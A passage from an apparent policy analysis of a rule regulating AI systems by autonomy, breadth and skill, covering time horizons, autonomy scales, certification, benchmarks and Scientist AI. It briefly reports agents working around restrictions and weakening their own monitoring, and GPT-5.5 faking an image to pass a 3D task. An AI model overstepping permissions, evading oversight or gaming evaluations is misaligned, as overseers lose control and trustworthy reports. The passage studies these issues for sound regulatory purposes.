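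*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides statistical evidence of the same overlap. It reanalyses results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, giving each model one ability score by a method examiners use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. In practice, the horizon seems to rank models by general ability at software tasks. The ability score may also partly reflect autonomy, because the models did all the tasks unaided, and the data cannot separate the two.

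A regulator could test autonomy separately from skill by keeping every step equally hard and varying only the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes would finish a 100-step task 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. If it finishes 80% of such tasks, it must be catching and repairing nearly four in five of its mistakes. Catching and repairing mistakes is much closer to what people mean by autonomy, and a highly skilled model could be bad at it.

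### Grading autonomy by the human's role

Another approach is to ask what the human still does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to one with ten levels for remote-controlled work under the sea, and notes that the well-known levels of driving automation now anchor regulation. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They illustrate the levels with a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy:

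| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important action. |
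| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off. |

The model, its tools and the request are the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. If they are right, a combination rule can require developers to reduce an agent's autonomy without making it less capable.

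Other scales focus on the agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, distinguishes scales that grade the user's role from those that grade the agent's role or its performance on tasks. It puts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale in the last group. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality separately, then combines the grades into a profile. The invoice agent's profile would show high autonomy but low goal complexity and generality, a difference that a time horizon does not show. But a regulator would need a separate test for each grade. It could check efficacy by listing the agent's tools and permissions, and goal complexity by setting tasks with several competing aims.

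Feng and colleagues propose using certificates to check permitted autonomy. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of its agent and evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would run its own private tests and then certify the agent for a particular model, set of tools and operating environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate. This restriction is probably necessary, but developers update agents so often that the certifying body would have to work quickly.

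Evaluators would first run the agent without a user and rate it level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it falls short, they would repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The least user involvement it needs would determine its level.

This procedure can place the same agent at two different levels. Suppose a developer takes an agent that could finish a task alone and programs it to wait for approval before each purchase. When evaluators run it alone, it stops at the first purchase and fails, so they put it at level 4. If they switch off the approval step, it succeeds and belongs at level 5. A regulator needs both the first result, which describes the autonomy the agent is permitted, and the second, which describes its ability.

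Even an approval step that nobody can switch off may do very little to reduce risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. A regulator could test for this by mixing a few obviously bad requests in with the real ones and counting how many of the bad ones users reject.

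### Permitted and actual autonomy

A certificate is also of limited use if the agent exceeds its permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports of agents taking unauthorised actions. Some worked around a restriction when they should have stopped, and others treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring they were under. An inspector who read only the agents' instructions would have underestimated their autonomy.

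Measuring an agent's actual autonomy requires logs that the agent cannot edit, so that an auditor can compare what it did with what it was permitted to do. A regulator could also stage obstacles, such as a task that requires a file the agent has no right to open, and see whether the agent asks for access, gives up or finds another way in.

Rare violations are hard to rule out with test runs. If an agent commits none in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Three thousand clean runs would show only that it probably breaks its permissions less than once in a thousand runs. An agent that does 100,000 jobs a day could still break them almost 100 times a day, even if it behaves the same way at work as it does in tests.

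Controls outside the agent would be a safer way to enforce permissions. For example, a server with no internet connection keeps an agent offline even if the agent would disobey an instruction not to use the internet. A rule could give a developer credit for low permitted autonomy only when such controls enforce it.

### Testing the proposal's wording

The Future of Life Institute uses the phrase "many-step tasks", but the number of steps is a poor measure of autonomy. METR finds that agents take fewer actions than people do, partly because they often write a whole program in one go. A better model may therefore need fewer steps for the same job and, by this measure, look less autonomous than the model it replaced. The time a skilled person would need for the job avoids this problem, although it reflects skill as well as autonomy.

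The other half of the test, "without significant human oversight or intervention", is easier to apply at the ends of Feng and colleagues' scale than at the levels between. A level 1 agent clearly fails it. A level 4 agent might work on a project for a week and ask a human only for a password. A developer could call that a significant intervention because the work would have stopped without it, and a regulator could reply that the human contributed almost nothing.

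At level 5, users can still read the logs and switch the agent off, so a developer could argue that the agent is under significant "oversight" and therefore isn't autonomous. Developers could then exempt the most independent agents by hiring people to watch them. The definition should count only help that the agent would fail without, and it should exclude bare approvals and passwords.

### A line that would last a year

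At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). If that pace holds, the best public models will reach horizons of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to be near that level, and regulators would struggle to test for it. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to go beyond the length of METR's earlier tasks, which took people up to about 30 hours. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks of 270 hours would take 24,300 hours, about 12 years of full-time work for one person.

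A lower, fixed threshold is easier to defend. For example, a regulator could treat a system as strong in autonomy if, with good scaffolding and no human input except approvals and passwords, it completes at least half of a set of tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours. Such a system could finish a day's skilled work before a supervisor who checks every few hours noticed a mistake. The regulator would need only tasks of about that length and would not have to fit a curve. With 40 tasks, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Even an error of a factor of two in the horizon would amount to only 3.6 months of progress.

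This line would still mean the same thing a year later, but it would exempt few new general-purpose agents. The best public models are already well past it on METR's tasks. A developer whose model has a horizon of only 48 minutes today would have a model past the line within a year if its models improved at the same pace. For general-purpose agents, the autonomy condition would soon depend mostly on whether the developer could show that controls outside the agent hold it to a lower level.

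## Measuring breadth and skill

An agency would probably score breadth and skill from the same test results, because it must set a standard for doing a task well before it can count the kinds of task a system does well. That standard matters a lot for current AI models, which do expert work on some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues, in their 2023 Google DeepMind paper, tried to separate the two traits with a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows compare a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill. It has one column for narrow systems and another for general ones:

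| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
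| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The grid puts AlphaFold and ChatGPT in different columns, which no single scale could do. But it has only two degrees of breadth, and a general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most tasks. ChatGPT could already write short essays at the competent level in 2023, but Morris and colleagues put it in the bottom row because it was worse at most other things. So for general systems, the rows measure breadth as well as skill.

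### Ten abilities and one total

The grid refers to a "wide range" of tasks without listing them. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a later definition that builds on the grid by supplying a list. It comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these into ten abilities, which they adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from decades of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100:

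| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

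By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any newer models to their website. Todd expects GPT-5.4 with good scaffolding to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but gives no score.

The total score doesn't show how a system's points are spread across the ten abilities. GPT-5 has a total of 57, and so would a hypothetical system that scored 5.7 for every ability. If a regulator counts the abilities with a score of at least 5, the hypothetical system has ten and GPT-5 has five. If the minimum is 6, GPT-5 still has five and the hypothetical system has none, so the regulator's choice of minimum determines which system counts as broader.

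Hendrycks and colleagues give a starker example, a system that scores 90 in total but zero for storing long-term memories. It would forget everything it learned on the job, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects that an ordinary average can make a system with a crippling weakness look broadly capable. The geometric mean, which the product rule uses, penalizes a single weakness too heavily, and would give GPT-5 a score of zero because of one missing ability.

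The choice of abilities matters as much as the way of combining them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement:

generality = 0.5 × average of four cognitive scores + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system that could do all mental work and no physical work would score 50% on this measure. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so the same system could score 100% on theirs. Their choice seems better for a rule about AI that might hack a bank or design a virus, since neither task requires physical skills.

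The standard of a well-educated adult is suitable for breadth but too low for skill, so a combination rule needs a different bar for each trait. If "broad" meant expert-level performance in many fields, every broad system would also be highly skilled, and the skill condition would be redundant. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this problem by requiring a general model to match experts "across a broad range of tasks" before its skill counts as strong. A rule could instead require ordinary adult competence in most fields for breadth, and expert performance in at least one important field for skill. That rule would cover a model with expert skill in virology but only ordinary competence in everything else, whereas the institute's wording might exempt it.

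### Tasks a system was not trained for

The institute's definition of breadth also includes whether a system succeeds at tasks that its developer did not specifically train it to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the pocket calculator to explain the appeal of this idea. The calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not learn the new jobs they retrained for. A system that can learn new work is broader than its current list of abilities suggests.

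A regulator could test this by inventing tasks after a model's training has ended, such as a game with unfamiliar rules or a program in a made-up programming language. People would attempt both the new tasks and the familiar ones used for comparison, to check that the new ones were no harder. The battery from Hendrycks and colleagues includes a small test of this kind, in which a system must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 did not earn the one point out of 100 that this test is worth.

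This measure works badly as a legal definition on its own. Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model to do, and each invented task loses its value once developers can train on it. A developer that deliberately trained a model for a thousand occupations could also argue that the model was narrow because it had succeeded only at what it was trained for. Counting the fields in which a system is competent avoids that argument, and newly invented tasks can serve as a check on the count.

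### The European Commission's shortcut

The EU needed a way to identify "general-purpose" models without testing hundreds of them for breadth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a shortcut. The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if both of these are true:

- Its training used more than 10^23 FLOP.
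- It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The draft had set the compute threshold at 10^22 operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that would be about 17 trillion tokens.

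The test is only indicative. Freshfields notes that a model for transcribing speech or sharpening images stays outside the definition even if it passes both conditions, and that a model below the compute threshold can still count if it is clearly general. This flexibility is useful because the output condition is a rough guide to breadth. Generating language is a reasonable sign of breadth, since people can describe almost any office task in words, but generating images is a poor one. The Future of Life Institute names image generators as examples of systems that are *not* broad, while the Commission's test presumes that large ones are.

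The shortcut is easy to apply, and a developer can use it before training. But it cannot rank models by breadth, and it covers many of them. The Stack reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and possibly 126 more. This does little harm in the EU, because the heaviest duties require a separate finding of systemic risk. A combination rule that used the shortcut for breadth would treat nearly every commercial chatbot as broad, so it could distinguish among them only by autonomy and skill.

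### Which experts, how long and how many tries

A regulator has to compare a system with people to score its skill, but "human expert level" could refer to very different people. Even a fairly weak model might outperform the median professional on some tasks, whereas matching the 99th percentile could require work that only a handful of people can do. Estimating percentiles also requires data from many people, because a regulator with only one expert per task cannot tell whether that expert was typical.

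Time limits can change the result too. Models write quickly, so a one-hour limit tends to favour them, while a longer one gives people more chance to find and fix their mistakes. A regulator could give people and models the same time or budget, or let each work as they normally would and compare only the results. The last option is closest to what a customer or an attacker would do.

The institute's definition refers to the tasks a model "performs best", and choosing the best of many results favors lucky ones. Suppose a test has 23 fields with ten tasks each, and a system has a 40% chance of success at every task. The chance that it passes at least seven tasks in a given field is about 5%, but the chance that it does so in at least one of the 23 fields is about 73%. A regulator would probably find a field in which the system looked much better than it was. The regulator could guard against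 this by retesting the system on new tasks in its best field.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index illustrates these choices. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 240 freelance projects, most of them from the hiring platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

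Mazeika and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files that the professional received.
2. It produces the finished work without human help.
3. Three people each compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.
4. The majority decides. The agent's score, called its automation rate, is the share of projects it passes.

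In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. Many agents submitted corrupted files or unfinished work, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16% (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). According to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 21.25% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.83%, a difference of one project. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

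That score may be closer to professional level than it looks. If two freelancers are equally good, each should match or beat the other at least half the time, so a system as good as the professionals would score a little over 50%, not 100%. The professional score might even be below 50%, because the freelancers chose which of their past projects to sell and may have chosen their best. A regulator could measure it by hiring a second freelancer for every project. The original work cost $143,991 in total, so hiring ten new professionals per project would cost about $1.4 million plus the judges' pay, and would also give a rough estimate of the 90th percentile of professional skill.

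The judging should also be rechecked. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they judged at first was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, random judges would agree only about half the time, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative. Judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, which is enough to notice that a video is only eight seconds long but perhaps not to find a subtle error in an architect's plan.

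The index measures skill with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way at Fable 5.2's level. It measures breadth much less well, because a score of 41.3% could mean passing about two-fifths of the projects in every category, or nearly all the projects in some categories and none in the rest. Each category has only about ten projects, so the error within each would be around 30 points. The index also leaves out tutoring, teamwork and other work that involves dealing with people. Because agents work alone, a low score could reflect a lack of autonomy as well as a lack of skill. The index still adds information beyond METR's time horizons, because Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones.

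### How testing conditions move a score

A test is saturated when the best systems get nearly full marks, so it can no longer distinguish between them. GPT-5 had 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, yet Fable 5.2 could not score higher than GPT-5 on mathematics. A saturated test can still place a system correctly above or below a fixed line at the level of an educated adult, but a regulator that wants to draw a line at expert level needs harder questions.

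A model that has seen the test questions in training can score above a threshold it would otherwise have missed. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to detect this contamination. The direct risk is small for the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that only ten projects are public and that the official scores use the other 230. Even if the public projects counted, memorising all ten would add at most 4.2 percentage points. Training on thousands of similar projects could add far more, but that would be a real gain in skill, though it might make the score weaker evidence of breadth.

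The way evaluators set up a test can have larger effects:

| Change in the test | System | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different scaffolding | GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index | 0.8% becomes 1.7% |
| Software as the judge instead of people | GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index | 6.3% becomes 17.9% |
| Software as the judge instead of people | Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index | 8.3% becomes 18.8% |
| Outside tools allowed | GPT-5 on the ten abilities | 57 becomes at most 71 |
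| Puzzles as text instead of images | Leading models of 2025 on a visual IQ test | 15 to 40 points higher |

If the line were set at 10% on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would both have fallen below it when graded by human judges but above it when graded by the software. The Center for AI Safety had tuned the software to match human decisions on earlier models. It still ranked models in nearly the right order but scored the new ones far too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. The scaffolding effect for GPT-5 amounts to two projects, which could be chance. But the center has since given agents better scaffolding, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their work, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better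 testing.

The figure of 71 is an upper limit, because notes and web search could at most restore the ten points GPT-5 lost for storing memories and the four it lost for making up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested memory without outside tools, and *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues that this made GPT-5's zero for storing memories inevitable. Excluding tools makes sense for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to know which abilities the model itself has. A regulator should allow them, since an attacker would not care whether an agent remembered a password or looked it up. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open whether performance with prompting is enough, which a legal test would have to specify.

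Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report the puzzle result in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* and infer that the models could reason about the puzzles but had trouble seeing them. A regulator interested in reasoning should therefore use the higher score, while one that needs to know whether an agent can operate software by looking at a screen should use the lower.

Safeguards can also lower a model's score without making the model less able. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one general index went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's safeguards had flagged them. Some evaluators included these effects in Fable 5's score, and others tried to exclude them. If a rule is based on maximum capability, regulators should test the model with its safeguards off and give credit for the safeguards separately. Missile controls similarly ignore operational limits on range.

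Each result also applies to only one version of a model. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index and its successor scored 41.3%, so a single upgrade would have crossed any threshold set between those scores. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. A skill score should expire when a new version of the model is released.

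## Whether autonomy, breadth and skill can be kept apart

A rule that permits systems with any two of the three traits assumes that developers can make a system strong in two and keep it weak in the third. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one trait tends to raise the others, and he warns in *Keep the Future Human* that it may be hard to build a very broad and skilled system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

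We have good reasons to expect autonomy, breadth and skill to be linked. An agent that plans a week of work has to predict what each step will lead to, and the same ability helps it answer difficult questions. Broad knowledge helps it recover when a plan fails unexpectedly. If the three traits always rose together, hardly any system would be strong in exactly two of them, and a regulator could save effort by measuring only one.

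### One factor behind many tests

The main evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and find the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variance, a measure of how much the models differ. With plenty of models, the best sum explains little more than a tenth of the variance if ten tests are unrelated, and nearly all of it if they measure the same thing. Psychologists analyse human intelligence tests in much the same way and call what the tests share a general factor.

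AI models seem to have a stronger general factor than people do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that one factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. They warned that their tests may have been unusually alike, which would inflate the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) all found an even stronger factor.

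| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting some models at several settings | 12 | 79% |

The statistical methods differ slightly, so small gaps between these figures mean little.

Epoch AI relies on the same pattern for its Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. A model scores higher if it does well on harder tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one factor explained only about half the variance in an earlier set of 39 benchmarks. The analysis used estimates for the many scores missing from that set. A much weaker second factor separated models that were good at working as agents from models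 good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

Epoch AI also publishes correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two tests rank every model the same way. The median correlation is 0.73. It is nearly as high for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for tests from the same category (0.79).

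### Why the tests may exaggerate the link

Part of the pattern comes from comparing models of different ages. Recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so even unrelated abilities would appear linked, just as shoe size and vocabulary are among children of different ages. Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, and the main factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 entries, the true fall could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The adjusted figures are more useful to a regulator, who would mostly classify models released at about the same time.

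The link may also be weakening. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variance in scores on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise some models in reasoning, it explained 64%. The later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be chance.

A bigger problem is that the studies cover almost only general-purpose language models. The tests do not cover AlphaFold or self-driving cars, which are exactly the kind of system the rule is meant to treat more lightly. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. The *ADELE technical blog*, on a method for testing AI abilities, attributes much of the disagreement about how many factors exist to changes in the set of models. For example,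 a 2023 study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), and the largest explained only a third of the variance that the tests shared.

### Whether autonomy follows the other two

These correlations are mostly between breadth and skill. A general-purpose model that does well in one field usually does well in others, so such models tend to be either both broad and skilled or neither. It is less clear whether autonomy rises with breadth and skill.

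Zhu included four tests of professional work or many-step tool use, such as operating a computer by typed commands. These tests did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in its scores on these four. *PACE* (2026) offers the explanation that agents need abilities, such as planning, writing code and checking results, which cheaper tests without tools already measure.

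Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, found a looser connection. They collected ordinary test scores for 15 models in seven areas, including reasoning and knowledge. Using 1,451 records of the same models working as customer-service agents for a bank, they graded seven parts of the job, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors. For each developer in turn, they tried to predict how well its models would do as agents, using only what they had learned from the other developers' models.

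Predicting models' scores as agents from their ordinary test scores gave only 37% less squared error than guessing the average every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8 out of 100 as an agent against a prediction of 68.5, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7 against a prediction of 62.7. Ordinary tests were worst at predicting how well a model would recover from errors and whether it would stop at the right time. Those abilities are close to what people mean by autonomy, so this is some of the best evidence that autonomy and skill can vary separately. But the study covered only 15 models and one kind of work.

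*AgentVQA* (2026), which tests how well agents understand images, provides similar evidence. Its ranking of models had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with their rankings on three general tests. Given all this evidence, a reasonable guess is that any two of autonomy, breadth and skill have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 in today's general-purpose models.

### How correlation empties the permitted class

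A simple model shows what such correlations would do to the rule. Suppose each trait follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), every pair of traits has the same correlation r, and a regulator sets each threshold at the median, so that half of all systems are strong in any given trait. The share of systems that are strong in both of two particular traits, say autonomy and breadth, is a standard result, with the arcsine in radians:

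strong in both = 1/4 + arcsin(r) ÷ 2π

Such a system is either strong in all three traits or strong in exactly those two. There are three possible pairs of traits, all equally common, so:

strong in both = strong in all three + (strong in exactly two) ÷ 3

Bell curves are symmetrical, so as many systems are strong in all three traits as in none, and as many are strong in exactly two as in exactly one. This makes the first two shares in the table below add up to one half. Solving the equations gives:

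strong in all three = 1/8 + 3 arcsin(r) ÷ 4π

strong in exactly two = (1 − 2 × strong in all three) ÷ 2

| Correlation r | Strong in all three | Strong in exactly two | Restricted share of systems with at least two strong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.73 | 32.0% | 18.0% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 39.2% | 10.8% | 78% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Half of all systems have at least two strong traits, whatever the correlation between the traits. The rule permits three-quarters of these systems if the traits are unrelated, but fewer than a quarter if the correlation is 0.9.

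Strong correlation between the traits also makes the combination rule work much like a single threshold. Suppose a regulator tested only autonomy and restricted every system above the median. At a correlation of 0.9, the outcome would differ from that of the full rule for only 11% of systems. If the traits were unrelated, it would differ for 37.5%.

Real thresholds would probably be much higher than the median, which helps the rule somewhat. If only a tenth of systems count as strong in each trait, at a correlation of 0.9 about 5.6% of systems are strong in all three and 3.7% in exactly two. The rule would still permit about 40% of the systems with at least two strong traits. If the traits were unrelated, it would permit 96% of them, because only one system in a thousand would be strong in all three.

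The model describes systems that companies built when they had no legal reason to limit any trait. A rule would give them one, as the 2022 chip rule did for Nvidia. The correlation between calculating speed and transfer rate in Nvidia's earlier data-centre chips would have made the H800 seem unlikely.

Whether developers can keep autonomy, breadth and skill apart depends on why these traits are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so improving a model at one task improves it at all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models are good at many things because customers want that and developers pay for it. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. But a developer could easily leave out one trait in the contingent world, while in the deep world it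 would have to give up some of the others too.

Epoch AI regards the second factor in its data as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Better evidence would come from developers that have tried to separate the traits.

### Narrow systems

Narrow systems are the clearest evidence that high skill does not require breadth, at least for tasks with a fixed form and a clear measure of success. AlphaFold has expert skill with almost no breadth, and Aguirre notes that it took about a hundred-thousandth as much training compute as GPT-4. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo were likewise superhuman at one task and useless for anything else.

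Self-driving cars are a harder case. They combine autonomy with skill at what looks like a single task, and Aguirre says fairly small AI systems can drive with fair reliability. But he also says a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough for the road. A driver who has never seen a mattress fall off a lorry can still guess what is about to happen, but a narrow system may be unable to. If developers have to keep adding general knowledge to handle rare events, a very good self-driving system may end up quite broad.

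Aguirre thinks a developer with a fixed amount of compute might use half to train a general model and the other half to train that model to a very high level in a narrower range of tasks. The result would be superhuman in its speciality and nearly human at most other things. It may well be a better product than a purely narrow system, but it would be hard to call narrow under the rule. So keeping a system narrow is easy for protein structures and board games, but probably much harder for open-ended work such as driving, medicine or law.

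### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep knowledge of one subject out of a general model by removing that subject from its training data. Unlike training the model to refuse questions, this leaves no knowledge for a user to uncover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models knew far less about the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also largely resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail after far less retraining.

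The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, and an agent with web access could look up much of what its developer had removed. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might be able to work out some of the missing facts from what remains. Filtering probably works best when the danger lies in specific facts, but hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer could not remove without making the model useless for software.

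The filtering result is encouraging for a combination rule because it shows that developers can separate one field from the rest, which would be good evidence in a safety case. But a model that knows nothing about viruses can still be an expert in dozens of other fields, so it would be as broad as before by almost any measure. It also hasn't been shown that removing text can make a skilled model less autonomous.

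### An AI that predicts but does not act

The most ambitious attempt to separate the traits is "Scientist AI", a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires affordances (ways to affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, all at once. Their argument is much like Aguirre's, except that it splits autonomy into two parts and merges breadth with skill. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very limited affordances.

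Scientist AI's design rests on the claim that a system can understand the world without preferring any particular outcome. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build it, says this holds for understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope". If that is right, autonomy need not rise with breadth and skill. A weather model is a modest example, since it can become more accurate without developing a preference about the weather.

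LawZero's most relevant result so far is a formal safety case from 2026. In it, LawZero argues that a predictor with a hidden goal would have to distort many of its answers in a coordinated way, and that training for accuracy does not encourage this distortion and penalizes it. LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The safety case covers the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, but not unintended errors, deliberate misuse or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor.

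A formal argument also cannot show that such a system would be as skilled as models that learn by acting. Developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning. If the best way to become good at research is to run experiments and learn from failures, a system that only predicts may fall behind. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agentic behaviour might arise in subtle, unintended ways.

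Misuse is the more serious objection for a regulator. Anybody with access to an excellent predictor could ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and ask again. Simple scaffolding could automate this, and the combined system would then be an agent even though the predictor had no goals itself. LawZero is already researching agentic versions, and customers would probably want them. Aguirre's own suggestions, "myopic" models that plan poorly by design and "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, have the same difficulty. A myopic model would also be bad at any science or engineering that requires planning, and a user might get around an oracle's restriction by asking for a prediction instead of advice.

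How the rule would classify Scientist AI depends on how it defines autonomy. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, Scientist AI is passive because it takes no actions, so it would be permitted as a system with only two strong traits, breadth and skill. Under Aguirre's definition, which also covers systems that are easy to turn into agents, it may well count as autonomous. Its developer could then probably qualify for the lighter treatment only by keeping the model on its own servers and blocking attempts to turn it into an agent.

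## How an AI developer could escape a combination rule

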